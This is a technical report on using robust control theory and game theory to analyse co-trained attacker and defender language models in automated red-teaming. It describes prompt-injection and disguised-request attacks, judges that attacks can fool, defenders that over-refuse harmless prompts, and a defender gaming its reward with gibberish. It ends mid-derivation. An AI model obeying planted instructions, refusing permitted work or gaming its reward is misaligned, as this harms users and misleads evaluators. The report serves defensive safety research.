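# What worst-case robust control theory implies for learned adversaries in AI red-teaming

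## Automated red-teaming and worst-case control: the basic ideas

Automated red-teaming uses one AI model, the attacker, to find inputs that make another model, the defender, break its developer's rules. For example, the defender might give instructions for a crime, or upload a private file because a web page contained an instruction to do so. Human testers do the same work by hand. Developers now also train the attacker for the task, and some use co-training, in which the attacker and defender are trained in the same run so that each adapts to the other.

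Robust control theory studies controllers, such as autopilots, that must keep working under the worst disturbance they could meet. It treats the disturbance as an opponent. Differential game theory, a close relative, studies two opponents who steer the same moving system toward opposing goals. Mathematicians have worked on such contests since the 1950s and have theorems about when a solution exists, how to compute it and what it guarantees. Co-trained language models are in a similar contest, but few theorems cover it. Whether the older results apply depends on how well the two problems match.

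### The red-teaming loop

The attacker starts each round by writing a prompt or planting text in something the defender will read, such as a tool's output. The defender responds, and a judge, usually a classifier or another language model, scores the response for harm. Reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's weights to make high-reward outputs more likely, then updates the attacker, the defender or both.

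*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) introduces Self-RedTeam, a complete version of this loop in which one language model plays both attacker and defender. Each round starts from a seed prompt, which may be harmful or harmless. The attacker rewrites the seed to make a harmful request look innocent or a harmless one look suspicious. The defender answers the rewritten prompt without access to the attacker's private reasoning. The judge then checks whether the request was harmful, whether the response was harmful, and whether the response was a refusal. The defender earns points for harmless responses and for refusing only when the request was harmful; the attacker gets the same points with the sign reversed. Without the harmless seeds, a defender could win every round by refusing everything.

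If $r$ is the defender's score, between −1 and 1, the core of the game is

$$\min_{\pi_A}\max_{\pi_D}\;\mathbb{E}\big[r(y_A,y_D)\big],$$

where the attacker draws its prompt $y_A$ from the strategy $\pi_A$ and the defender draws its response $y_D$ from the strategy $\pi_D$, given that prompt. What one side gains the other loses, which makes this a zero-sum game. The actual training reward departs from that a little. Both roles earn points for correct formatting, the attacker earns points for preserving the seed's intent, and both pay a penalty for drifting from a reference model, the model from which training started. These extra terms do not cancel between the players, so the game in training is only approximately zero-sum.

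Simpler versions leave out part of the loop. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022) kept the defender fixed. One model generated half a million questions, a classifier flagged the offensive replies, and the researchers fine-tuned a new attacker on the questions that had produced those replies. *MART* (2023) updated both models, but in alternating rounds of fine-tuning and without reinforcement learning. The attacker also doesn't have to be the user. In OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), the attacker can control part of a file, an email or a tool's output.

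### Designing for the worst disturbance

A control engineer starts with a system to steer, say an aircraft. Its state (position, speed, orientation) changes under two inputs: the controller's commands and disturbances such as gusts. A cost measures how far the aircraft strays from its course and how much effort the corrections take. Write $K$ for the controller, $w$ for the disturbance and $J(K,w)$ for the cost. The engineer can then choose $K$ to solve either of two problems:

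$$\min_K\;\mathbb{E}_w\big[J(K,w)\big]\qquad\text{or}\qquad \min_K\;\max_{w\in W} J(K,w).$$

The left-hand problem is to perform well on average, given a probability distribution for the gusts. The right-hand problem is to find the best guarantee that holds for every gust in an allowed set $W$. According to *A General Introduction to Minimax (H∞-Optimal) Designs* (Başar and Bernhard, 2008), an average-case design that assumed Gaussian noise was one of the two approaches that dominated the 1960s and early 1970s.

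Measuring a controller's average performance requires a probability distribution over disturbances. Zames (1981), in *Feedback and Optimal Sensitivity*, pointed out that in many practical problems the engineer knows only that the disturbance belongs to some set. In audio design, his example, the disturbance is often one of many narrow-band signals in the audible range rather than a single signal spread across all of it. A controller that copes well with the spread-out signal may still do badly on one particular tone. The theory that grew from his paper, H-infinity control, measures a controller by its gain, which is the largest ratio of the size of the harm to the size of the disturbance that caused it.

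Dividing by the disturbance's size, or limiting that size in advance, is essential. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots to walk and balance while a second learned agent pushed them, and noted that an unreasonably strong opponent can always keep the robot from doing its task. If the opponent applies no force, the result is ordinary training. According to *Taming the Adversary* (2026), an opponent with no limit can raise the cost indefinitely by pushing harder, and training fails to settle on a meaningful pair of strategies.

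An obvious objection to worst-case control is that disturbances such as wind are not adversaries. *Robust and optimal control* (Doyle, 1996) concedes that worst-case treatment of noise would seem misguided on its own, but defends it because the same mathematics also covers errors in the engineer's model of the system. Red-teaming doesn't need this defence, because people who attack language models do look for the weak point. In this one respect, the worst-case theory fits language models better than it fits aircraft.

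### How the two subjects met

The game-theoretic side began with work on missiles at the RAND Corporation, a research institute then working largely on military problems for the US Air Force. Rufus Isaacs joined RAND in 1948. According to MacTutor's *Rufus Philip Isaacs*, he and his colleagues were looking for the best way for a missile to chase an aircraft, and found they couldn't answer the question without also asking how the aircraft should best evade. His first paper on such games dates from 1951, but the theory stayed in internal RAND documents until his 1965 book, as Breitner notes in *Rufus Philip Isaacs and the Early Years of Differential Games*. Control theorists saw the relevance in the 1960s, though Başar and Bernhard say that differential games were then too immature to yield general design methods. Zames's worst-case formulation came around 1980, by a different mathematical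 route, and by the early 1990s Başar and Bernhard had recast it as a dynamic game between controller and disturbance. Pinto and colleagues applied the idea to reinforcement learning in 2017. In 2023, *MART* and *Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games* co-trained language models, and the latter made an approximate equilibrium its explicit goal. More recent systems, such as Self-RedTeam and the one in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025), update both sides continually during training.

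### Where the match holds and where it is loose

| Control theory | Red-teaming |
|---|---|
| Controller | Defender |
| Disturbance | Attacker |
| State of the system | Conversation so far, including tool outputs |
| Cost | Harm, as scored by the judge |
| Disturbance budget | Limits on what the attacker may write, where and how often |

A conversation can be modeled mathematically as a system with a state. *GenCtrl* (2026) formally defines dialogue as a control system that is stochastic, nonlinear and moves in discrete steps, one per turn. The user is the controller, steering the model. In red-teaming, the structure is the same, but the user is the disturbance. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) maps the dialogue history to a point in a numerical space and divides that space into safe and unsafe regions, much as an engineer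 would mark out the speeds at which an aircraft stalls.

The correspondence is inexact in three parts. One is the dynamics, the rule by which the state changes. A control engineer usually has equations for it, often linear ones. A developer who holds a language model's weights can compute its next response to any given message, but has no closed-form equation to solve for the message with the worst effect. The problem is hard even with equations. Bernhard (2015), in *Pursuit-Evasion Games and Zero-sum Two-person Differential Games*, reports that no practical solution method exists beyond three or four state dimensions, except for games with linear dynamics and quadratic costs. A language model's internal state has thousands of dimensions.

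Text also has no natural measure of size. Researchers studying image classifiers could limit an attacker to changing each pixel by at most 8/255 of its range. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Position* that this limit made sense because a slightly altered image of a cat still shows a cat, so the correct answer doesn't change. A language model should never produce harmful output, however far the input is from the original, so researchers almost always let the attacker write anything. As substitutes for a size limit, OpenAI specifies which text the attacker controls in each scenario, and other developers penalise the attacker for straying from ordinary text. Neither provides a quantity whose small values reliably mean small effects, as a budget of force does in control theory.

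Red-teaming relies on a judge to score harm because harm in text has no formal definition, whereas an engineer's cost function, even a badly chosen one, is an explicit formula. Rando and colleagues report, among other problems, that many judges count any response that is not a refusal as a successful attack, even when it is harmless, and that judges can themselves be fooled by attacks. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested judges on responses produced under attack and found many of them close to random guessing, with accuracy depending heavily on the target model. In *MART*, the violation rate had fallen after several rounds of training by 84.7% according to an automatic reward model, but by 53.7% according to human evaluators. Any theorem about the red-teaming game is therefore about the judge's scores, and it applies to harm only as far as those scores track harm.

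### A game small enough to solve

This toy example uses invented numbers to define the terms. The attacker can either disguise a harmful request or plant an instruction in a tool's output. The defender can guard mainly against one of these attacks. Each entry is an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the defender fails.

| | Disguised request | Planted instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Request guard | 10% | 50% |
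| Planting guard | 40% | 20% |

A best response is the strategy that does best against a fixed opponent. If the defender always uses the request guard, the attacker's best response is the planted instruction, for 50%. The defender's best response to planted instructions is the planting guard, and the attacker's best response to the planting guard is the disguised request. The defender's best response to disguised requests is the request guard again, so the best responses form a cycle and no pair of fixed choices is stable.

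The players can reach an equilibrium by choosing at random. If the defender uses the request guard one time in three, both attacks succeed 30% of the time. If the attacker splits its attempts evenly, both guards fail 30% of the time. With both strategies in place, neither player can gain by changing alone, so the strategies form a Nash equilibrium, also called a saddle point in a zero-sum game. The value of the game is 30%, the result each side can guarantee whatever the other does. Every finite zero-sum game has such a value. For continuous-time games, proofs that a value exists typically require Isaacs's condition.

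Exploitability measures how far a strategy falls short of this. *Quantifying Feature Importance of Games and Strategies via Shapley Values* (2023) defines it for a single strategy as the opponent's best-response payoff minus the opponent's equilibrium payoff. A defender that always uses the request guard has an exploitability of 50 − 30 = 20 percentage points. A defender that picks its guard by a fair coin flip faces success rates of 25% for disguised requests and 35% for planted instructions, so its exploitability is 35 − 30 = 5 points.

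Now suppose the attacker has only learned to disguise requests. Against the coin-flipping defender, it is an approximate best response, with a success rate within ε = 10 percentage points of the best possible. It succeeds 25% of the time, which is below the value of the game, so a tester who trusted this result would think the defender better than optimal. Against the pure request guard, which is the most exploitable defender, it succeeds 10% of the time, the lowest rate in the table.

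Poker-playing software has the same problem on a larger scale. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) note in *Approximate Exploitability* that computing an exact best response requires a pass through the whole game tree, which is infeasible for a game like no-limit Texas hold'em, with about 10^160 decision points. They trained an attacker using search and reinforcement learning, then tested it in a simplified version of the game against deliberately bad players whose exploitability they could calculate. It found 98.9% of the available gain against a player that acts at random, but only 69% against one that always calls. An older method with a hand-written poker heuristic found 64.6% and 99.1%, respectively. The quality of an approximate attacker therefore depends partly on the defender it faces.

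Timbers and colleagues caution that a strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play is as exploitable as a program that always resigns. They suggest also measuring how much training an attacker needs to win.

### Attacks and certificates

Let $A$ be the set of allowed attacks, $H(d,a)$ the harm when defender $d$ meets attack $a$, and $h$ the most harm the developer will accept. A successful attack and a certificate of safety establish opposite statements:

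$$\text{attack: } \exists\, a\in A,\; H(d,a)>h \qquad\qquad \text{certificate: } \forall\, a\in A,\; H(d,a)\le h.$$

A single successful attack proves that a failure exists. A certificate is a checkable proof that no attack in $A$ causes a failure. A long run of failed attacks does not prove this unless it covers all of $A$, which takes two tests in the toy game but is infeasible for text.

A failed attack can become a certificate only if we can prove how close the attacker is to a best response. If it is exactly a best response, the harm it achieves is the maximum over $A$, so a low result means that nothing in $A$ can do more harm. If it is within ε of the best response, the harm it achieves plus ε is a valid upper bound. In red-teaming, ε is usually unknown, so the attacker's result is only a lower bound on the worst-case harm.

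Perrier (2025), in *Out of Control*, sees this as a reason to bring control theory into AI safety, since red-teaming provides evidence under specific conditions but no formal proof. Rando and colleagues see little hope of principled defences until someone defines harm and bounds the attacks. These positions are closer than they look, because a certificate needs a stated $A$ and a stated $H$, and control theory provides neither. It can only be used to work out what follows once both are stated.

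Guarantees also differ in what they cover. Liu and colleagues prove that a defender at a Nash equilibrium answers every prompt with a response the judge scores as safe, provided that a plain refusal scores zero. *MAGIC* (2026) objects that this holds only on average over the defender's random responses. A defender that scores +1 on nine responses and −1 on a tenth averages 0.8, but one in ten of its responses is still harmful.

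A valid certificate can also be too weak to use. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* starts from the lowest probability that the conversation stays safe after one adversarial message from an allowed set, and the natural extension is to multiply this probability across turns. With 95% per turn, the guaranteed probability of staying safe is about 60% after ten turns, 36% after twenty and 8% after fifty. A developer who needs a 90% guarantee has one for only the first two turns. These are lower bounds, so the defender may do much better in practice.

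## Theory: does the attacker-defender game have an equilibrium?

The attacker-defender game has a Nash equilibrium if each player can choose any probabilities over prompts and responses, but the classical theorems don't cover two neural networks of fixed size. Even at a Nash equilibrium, the defender can be unsafe on prompts the attacker never uses, unless the scoring rule or a stricter definition of equilibrium prevents it. These limits qualify what Jaques (2025) said in *Multi-agent RL for Provably Robust LLM Safety*, a talk on Self-RedTeam, which was that known results on zero-sum games carry over "trivially" to red-teaming, so the game has a Nash equilibrium at which the defender responds safely to any prompt.

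### Upper and lower values

The toy game with two guards and two attacks had a value of 30% only because both players could randomise. Without randomising, the result depends on who moves first. If the defender must commit to a guard and the attacker sees which one, the attacker can make the request guard fail 50% of the time and the planting guard 40%, so the defender's best choice is the planting guard. If the defender sees the attack before choosing, it always picks the better guard, and the attacker's best option is planted instructions, which succeed 20% of the time.

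Game theorists call 40% the upper value of this game and 20% the lower value. For a cost $J$ that the defender's choice $u$ should keep low and the attacker's choice $w$ should push up,

$$\underbrace{\max_w\min_u J(u,w)}_{\text{lower value}}\;\le\;\underbrace{\min_u\max_w J(u,w)}_{\text{upper value}},$$

and the game has a value when the two sides are equal.

In a differential game both players act continuously, so the question of who sees whose move comes up at every instant. Let the state $x$ change at the rate $f(t,x,u,w)$ until time $T$, when the controller pays a cost $g(x(T))$. The classical result, which Buckdahn, Li and Quincampoix (2012) review in *Value Function of Differential Games without Isaacs Conditions*, is that the upper and lower values coincide if, for every time $t$, state $x$ and vector $p$,

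$$\min_u\max_w\; p\cdot f(t,x,u,w)\;=\;\max_w\min_u\; p\cdot f(t,x,u,w).$$

This is Isaacs's condition. The vector $p$ stands for the slope of the value function, meaning how much a small push of the state in each direction would add to the final cost. The condition therefore requires that the order of moves make no difference over any single instant. If $H(t,x,p)$ is the common number, then the value $V(t,x)$ of a game that starts at time $t$ in state $x$ solves the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation:

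$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial t}+H(t,x,\nabla V)=0,\qquad V(T,x)=g(x).$$

Solving the game means working backward from the known final cost. The value at each moment equals the value a moment later, in the state that best play by both sides leads to. The solution covers every state, including those that two optimal players would never reach.

Isaacs's condition fails in a standard example where cost accumulates at the rate $(u-w)^2$. The controller chooses $u$ to minimize the cost, and the disturbance chooses $w$ to maximize it, both between −1 and 1. If the controller chooses after $w$ is known, it sets $u=w$ and the cost rate is 0. If the disturbance chooses after $u$ is known, it picks the endpoint farther from $u$, so the controller's best choice is $u=0$, which gives a cost rate of 1. Per unit of time, the lower value is therefore 0 and the upper value is 1.

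The gap comes from the cross term in $u^2-2uw+w^2$, which makes the best $u$ depend on $w$. With $u^2+w^2$ instead, the value is 1 whichever player moves first. Isaacs's condition holds whenever the two inputs contribute separate terms to the dynamics and the cost, as when a gust adds to the effect of the controller's commands.

Randomising also closes the gap. If the disturbance picks +1 or −1 by a fair coin flip that the controller can't see, the expected cost is

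$$\tfrac12(u-1)^2+\tfrac12(u+1)^2=u^2+1\;\ge\;1,$$

and the controller can hold the cost to 1 by playing $u=0$. The common value is 1, the same as the old upper value. Only the disturbance needs to randomise here.

Buckdahn and colleagues prove that this works whenever $f$ and $g$ are bounded and suitably smooth. They cut the time interval into short steps. At each step, both players know everything that has happened so far and draw their next inputs independently of each other. As the steps shrink, the upper and lower values converge to the same function, which solves a version of the equation above with inputs averaged over the players' random choices. An older device, the relaxed control, gives the same value by letting a player apply a probability distribution directly, as if the disturbance were half at +1 and half at −1 at every instant. *On martingale problems with continuous-time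 mixing and values of zero-sum games* (2013) traces its use in games to the early 1970s. That paper and *Value in mixed strategies for zero-sum stochastic differential games without Isaacs condition* (2014) extend the proof that a value exists to systems with random noise.

### What the existence theorems require

Three theorems cover most games in which each player makes one choice. "Compact" means, roughly, closed and bounded.

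| Theorem | Each player's options | Cost | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| von Neumann | Finitely many | Any | With randomising |
| Sion | A compact, convex set | Continuous, convex in the minimiser's choice, concave in the maximiser's | Without randomising |
| Glicksberg | A compact set | Continuous | With randomising |

The cost $(u-w)^2$ is convex in $w$ as well as in $u$, so Sion's theorem does not apply to it, but Glicksberg's does.

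*Beyond Local Nash Equilibria for Adversarial Networks* (2018) points out that all equilibria of a finite zero-sum game have the same payoff, and that combining a player's strategy from one equilibrium with the opponent's strategy from another also gives an equilibrium. A defender therefore doesn't have to guess which equilibrium the attacker has chosen.

Red-teaming meets these requirements if we treat strategies as tables. Cap the length of prompts and responses, so that there are finitely many of each. The attacker's strategy is then a list of probabilities, one for each prompt, and the defender's strategy is a list of probabilities over responses for each prompt. The expected score,

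$$\sum_{y_A}\pi_A(y_A)\sum_{y_D}\pi_D(y_D\mid y_A)\,r(y_A,y_D),$$

is linear in each player's table when the other's is fixed. The possible tables form a compact, convex set, so Sion's theorem applies and an equilibrium exists. This is the sense in which Jaques's first claim is trivial. Nobody could write the tables down: with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{500}$ prompts of 100 tokens.

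In practice, developers adjust a network's weights, and Sion's theorem doesn't cover the game over weights. *A Limited-Capacity Minimax Theorem for Non-Convex Games* (Gidel, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2020) gives two reasons. The first is that weights have no upper limit, so the set of options isn't compact, but this is easily fixed by imposing a limit. The second, which is intrinsic to neural networks, is that the payoff is not convex or concave in the weights. Averaging the weights of two defenders doesn't produce a defender that behaves like each of them half the time, and the result may behave like neither.

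Such games can lack an equilibrium. In a generative adversarial network, or GAN, one network (the generator) produces fake data, such as images, and another is trained to distinguish it from real data. *GANs May Have No Nash Equilibria* (2020) proves that some versions of this zero-sum game have no Nash equilibrium. However, a known result guarantees an equilibrium if the generator can reproduce the real data exactly.

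Gidel and colleagues recover part of the guarantee by looking at what the networks do instead of at their weights. In many games the payoff is well-behaved as a function of the players' probabilities but not of their weights. They show that an equilibrium exists if each player may mix several networks, that a fairly small mixture comes close to it, and that a single larger network can imitate the small mixture. The result is an approximate equilibrium between players of limited capacity. The red-teaming score is linear in each player's probabilities, so it has the form this argument needs. But because the last step requires a larger network, they do not prove that two networks of a given size, such as two 8-billion-parameter models, have an equilibrium.

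A developer could also randomise over whole networks by drawing a defender from a population for each conversation. If the weights are bounded and the payoff is continuous, Glicksberg's theorem guarantees an equilibrium of this kind. Gidel and colleagues consider distributions over weights impractical, and note that using them doesn't exactly match the original problem of training one pair of networks.

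### The defender reads the prompt first

Isaacs's condition matters when both players act at once. In a conversation they take turns, and the defender sees the prompt before it answers. If the defender can choose its response to each prompt separately, its problem splits into one small problem per prompt. Whatever the attacker does, the defender can't do better than the highest-scoring response to the prompt in front of it. The attacker, anticipating this, picks the prompt whose best response scores lowest. In terms of the defender's score, which the defender now wants to be high, the value is

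$$\min_{y_A}\;\max_{y_D}\; r(y_A,y_D),$$

and neither side needs to randomise. In the toy game, a defender that recognises the attack and switches guards accordingly faces a 20% success rate instead of 30%.

If the defender can respond to each prompt independently, it keeps this advantage even though the developer fixes its weights before users start looking for attacks. Its strategy then specifies the best response to every prompt in advance, so even an attacker who knows the whole strategy can't find a prompt with a worse result for the defender than the value above.

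A network uses the same weights for every prompt, though, so training it to handle one attack may make it worse at another. A defender that can learn only one of the two guards must again commit first, as in the earlier game with a success rate of 40%. The prompt-by-prompt argument therefore gives the best result any defender could achieve, and a real network may fall short of it.

### Self-RedTeam's safety theorem

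For their safety theorem, Liu and colleagues use an idealised score of −1 for an unsafe response and between 0 and 1 for a safe one. They assume that a plain refusal scores 0, since it is safe but unhelpful, although the proof only needs it to score at least 0. They prove in Theorem 1 that if $(\pi_A^*,\pi_D^*)$ is a Nash equilibrium, then $r(y_A,\pi_D^*(y_A))\ge 0$ for every prompt $y_A$.

The proof is by contradiction:

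1. Suppose the equilibrium defender gives an unsafe response to some prompt $y_A^0$.
2. An attacker that always sends $y_A^0$ holds the defender's score to −1. The equilibrium attacker must do at least as well, so the equilibrium score is also −1.
3. A defender that refuses everything would score at least 0 against the equilibrium attacker.
4. The equilibrium defender could therefore gain by switching to refusal, which contradicts the definition of an equilibrium.

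The reward that Self-RedTeam uses in training is a little different. Let $h$ be the number of points at stake for harmfulness and $k$ the number at stake for refusing correctly. Without the terms for formatting and for preserving the seed's intent, the defender's score is:

| | Harmless answer | Refusal | Harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompt | $h-k$ | $h+k$ | $-h-k$ |
| Harmless prompt | $h+k$ | $h-k$ | $-h+k$ |

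If $h$ is larger than $k$, every safe response scores above 0 and every harmful one scores below 0, so the theorem's assumptions hold. If $k$ is larger, refusing a harmless prompt scores below 0 and giving a harmful answer to it scores above 0, so the theorem no longer applies.

Liu and colleagues say in an appendix that the theorem describes a property of an equilibrium, does not guarantee that training reaches one, and concerns only the zero-sum core of the reward. They suggest treating the extra reward terms as constraints on the allowed strategies. For instance, the attacker must follow the format and remain able to produce harmless prompts, and the defender must not refuse harmless requests. The payoff is then still zero-sum, and they say the theorem applies "verbatim".

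Applied literally, the proof fails under these constraints because it compares the attacker with one that always sends the same prompt, and the defender with one that refuses everything. The constraints forbid both. We can fix this with a small change, by running the argument for one harmful seed at a time and comparing the defender with one that refuses harmful prompts and answers harmless ones safely. Training also uses penalties instead of strict constraints, and Liu and colleagues cite a standard result that sufficiently large penalties keep the error bounded. This step is harder to check because they don't calculate the bound. The appendix also doesn't discuss the KL penalty, which pulls both roles toward the reference model as well.

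### An unsafe equilibrium

The proof assumes the defender always gives the same response to a given prompt. When responses are random, the proof holds only for the average score, which is the objection from *MAGIC* described earlier. The following counterexample, which is original to this report, shows how bad a Nash equilibrium can be under the idealised score.

| | Attacker sends it | Defender's behaviour | Average score |
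|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | Always | Refuses, the best option, for 0 | 0 |
| Prompt B | Never | Scores +1 or −1 with equal chance | 0 |

The attacker has no reason to switch to prompt B, because both prompts give the same average score. The defender can't improve on prompt A, and it has no reason to improve on prompt B because the attacker never sends it. This is therefore a Nash equilibrium, even though a real user who sends prompt B will get an unsafe response half the time.

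Half is also the worst case. At an equilibrium with value $v$, the average score on every prompt must be at least $v$, or the attacker would switch to that prompt. If the response is unsafe with probability $q$, the average is at most $(1-q)-q$, so

$$q\;\le\;\frac{1-v}{2}.$$

With $v=0$ the limit is one half, and it reaches zero only when $v=1$.

One solution is to require the defender to play a best response on every prompt, whether or not the attacker uses it. *MAGIC* adopts this stricter definition, known as a subgame perfect equilibrium, and proves that every response the defender might give is then safe. On each prompt, a best response puts all of its probability on the highest-scoring responses. These score at least 0, because the defender can refuse and refusal scores at least 0. In the counterexample, the defender would have to score +1 on prompt B every time. Control theory already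 includes the same requirement. The Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation gives a value for every state, and a feedback controller that follows it acts optimally even in states it was not expected to enter.

The scoring rule can also make Nash equilibria safe on unused prompts. In Self-RedTeam's training reward, every prompt has a response that earns the maximum score, $h+k$. The value of the core game is therefore $h+k$, and the defender can average that much on a prompt only if every response it gives is perfect. An exact Nash equilibrium of this game therefore has no unsafe responses on unused prompts. The idealised score lacks this property because it gives 0 for refusing a harmful request, even when refusing is the best response. A developer who wants this property should assign the same top score to the right response on every prompt.

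Training doesn't directly enforce either solution. *MAGIC* trains its defender on prompts that the current attacker writes, so the defender gets no reward for a best response to other prompts, and its behaviour on those prompts depends on how well it generalises. *DACE* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) keeps *MAGIC*'s equilibrium as the ideal but says that training ends up in local optima, where the attacker relies on a few successful attacks and the defender forgets how to resist earlier ones.

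### A unique equilibrium, with conditions

*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* argues that its own game, AdvGame, has exactly one equilibrium. Each player maximises its reward minus a KL penalty, and the argument again treats strategies as tables. Take the defender first. For a given prompt $x$, it maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[R_D(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big),$$

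where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty makes this strongly concave in the table of probabilities, so there is a single best solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{R_D(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The attacker doesn't appear in this formula because it affects which prompts the defender receives, but not the best way to answer them. Once the defender's strategy is fixed, the attacker faces a problem of the same form, which also has a single solution. Together, the two solutions are the unique equilibrium. The argument doesn't require the game to be zero-sum.

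The KL penalties also remove the counterexample above, because the attacker's solution gives some probability to every prompt that its reference model could write. But the defender also gives some probability to every response that its own reference model could write, including unsafe ones. Suppose a safe and an unsafe response are equally likely under the reference model, the safe one earns 1 point more, and $\beta=0.1$. The odds of the unsafe response fall to $e^{-10}$, or about 1 in 22,000. That is low but above the zero in Self-RedTeam's theorem, and someone who sends the prompt many thousands of times could get the unsafe response.

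The uniqueness argument has a gap of its own. AdvGame's judge scores a response according to the original seed and whether that seed was harmful, but the defender sees only the attacker's rewritten prompt. The paper acknowledges that the equilibrium defender depends on the seed, while the trained defender has to infer it. A question about which medicines are dangerous together, for example, could be a faithful rewrite of a seed about home safety or of one about poisoning. The best response then depends on how often each kind of seed leads to that question, and the attacker controls this. For a defender that sees only $x$, the reward in the formula becomes an average over seeds $s$,

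$$\sum_s P(s\mid x)\,R_D(s,x,y),\qquad P(s\mid x)\propto \xi(s)\,\rho(x\mid s),$$

where $\xi(s)$ is how often seed $s$ occurs and $\rho(x\mid s)$ is the chance that the attacker turns it into $x$. The attacker's strategy $\rho$ is back in the defender's problem, so the two no longer separate. An equilibrium in tables still exists, by a standard fixed-point argument, because each player's objective is concave in its own table. The argument that there is only one fails. Self-RedTeam avoids this problem because its judge decides whether the rewritten prompt itself is harmful, and the defender can see that prompt.

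### Is the game zero-sum?

AdvGame argues that giving the attacker and defender opposite rewards, as Self-RedTeam does, makes the attacker's job too easy. The attacker can win by getting the defender to produce gibberish, which is neither a helpful answer nor a good way of deflecting a harmful request. The paper predicts that training on such a game will find a poor approximation of the equilibrium and produce a defender that isn't robust. AdvGame instead rewards the attacker when the defender complies on a harmful seed or deflects on a harmless one. The attacker then has to make the defender mistake one type of request for the other, and gets no reward for gibberish.

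Supporters of zero-sum training have two replies. Liu and colleagues say that extra requirements, such as correct formatting, can be imposed as constraints, which leaves the payoff zero-sum. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026), which also trains one model in both roles, argues that opposite rewards stabilise training and prevent degenerate solutions in which both players' scores rise together. Without opposite rewards, the players can indeed settle into behaviour that earns points for both but improves neither. Yu and colleagues keep a zero-sum core reward but add rewards for the attacker's formatting and the diversity of its attacks. They accept that this makes the whole game general-sum, meaning that one player's gain need not equal the other's loss.

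Whether the gibberish objection holds depends on the judge. AdvGame's judge compares two responses and picks the more compliant one or the better deflection, so gibberish loses. Self-RedTeam's judge only classifies whether a response is harmful and whether it is a refusal. If it classifies gibberish as harmless and not a refusal, the defender gets the maximum reward for answering a harmless prompt with gibberish. The attacker gains nothing by causing this, but the defender could learn to do it, and only the KL penalty and any additional training on ordinary conversations discourage that.

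In most games, an equilibrium strategy's guarantee against every opponent depends on the game being zero-sum. Otherwise, an equilibrium defender is only sure to be a best response to one particular attacker, and a real attacker may have other goals. For example, someone who wants to disrupt a service may be satisfied with gibberish. This matters less in red-teaming because the defender moves second. If it gives the best response to every prompt, the attacker's goals don't matter. The attacker's reward matters when the defender can't do this because its network is too small, it doesn't have access to the seed, or its training never covered the prompt. The reward then determines which weaknesses the attacker looks for and which ones the defender learns to fix.

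### How much existence settles

In the core game that Self-RedTeam trains on, an equilibrium is easy to construct. If a defender gives a perfect response to every prompt, every attacker gets the worst possible score, so any attacker is a best response. The perfect defender is therefore in equilibrium even with an attacker that types random letters. This means that the existence of an equilibrium in this game is no evidence that co-training produces a strong attacker, and that the safety theorem comes close to stating that a perfect defender is safe. The existence theorems for tables don't address the difficult question of whether a network of realistic size can be that defender.

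Even if an equilibrium exists, training may not reach it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that GAN training may circle around the equilibrium instead. In *Solving Neural Min-Max Games*, Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2025) prove that alternating training reaches a Nash equilibrium in a broad class of zero-sum games between neural networks, if the networks are wide enough and start from suitable weights. They believe this is the first such result for two-layer networks, but language models have dozens of layers.

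## Theory: the linear-quadratic game, where everything can be computed

If the dynamics are linear and the costs are quadratic, an engineer can calculate both players' equilibrium strategies and prove a bound on the harm that holds against every disturbance. The calculation requires the system's equations and a measure of the disturbance's size, and developers of language models have neither in a usable form.

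### The game

Let $x_t$ be the state at step $t$, $u_t$ the controller's command and $w_t$ the attacker's disturbance. The state moves by

$$x_{t+1}=Ax_t+Bu_t+Cw_t,$$

where $A$ describes what the system does when left alone, and $B$ and $C$ describe how each player moves it. The controller tries to minimise, and the attacker to maximise,

$$J=\sum_t\big(x_t^\top Qx_t+u_t^\top Ru_t-\gamma^2\,w_t^\top w_t\big).$$

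The first two terms measure the harm, which consists of distance from the target and effort spent on corrections. The last term subtracts $\gamma^2$ for each unit of energy the attacker uses, $w^\top w$. Control theorists call this a soft-constrained game because the attacker can use any amount of energy but is penalized for all of it. If $\gamma$ is large enough, the penalty prevents the problem described earlier, in which an opponent with no limit increases the harm indefinitely.

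An engineer who prefers a fixed budget can still use this game. Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Linear-Quadratic Control*, search for the disturbance penalty at which the attacker's best disturbance uses up the budget, then solve the game with that penalty.

### Solving it one step at a time

With a single state variable the solution takes a few lines. Suppose that the rest of the game, from the next state $x'$ onward, is worth $Px'^2$ for some number $P$. Let $y=Ax+Bu$ be where the state would go without a disturbance. The attacker's part of the problem is then

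$$P(y+Cw)^2-\gamma^2w^2\;=\;My^2-(\gamma^2-C^2P)(w-w^*)^2,$$

$$w^*=\frac{CP}{\gamma^2-C^2P}\,y,\qquad M=\frac{\gamma^2P}{\gamma^2-C^2P}.$$

If $\gamma^2>C^2P$, the squared term on the right can only reduce the attacker's payoff, so the attacker's best move is $w^*$. If $\gamma^2<C^2P$, a bigger push always increases the payoff, so the attacker has no best move.

The controller, expecting $w^*$, minimises $Ru^2+M(Ax+Bu)^2$. The solution is a fixed multiple of the state:

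$$u^*=-Kx,\qquad K=\frac{ABM}{R+B^2M}.$$

For the original guess to be consistent, the value of the game now must also be $P$ times the square of the state. That requirement is the Riccati equation, which in one dimension simplifies to

$$P=Q+\frac{A^2}{\dfrac1P+\dfrac{B^2}{R}-\dfrac{C^2}{\gamma^2}}.$$

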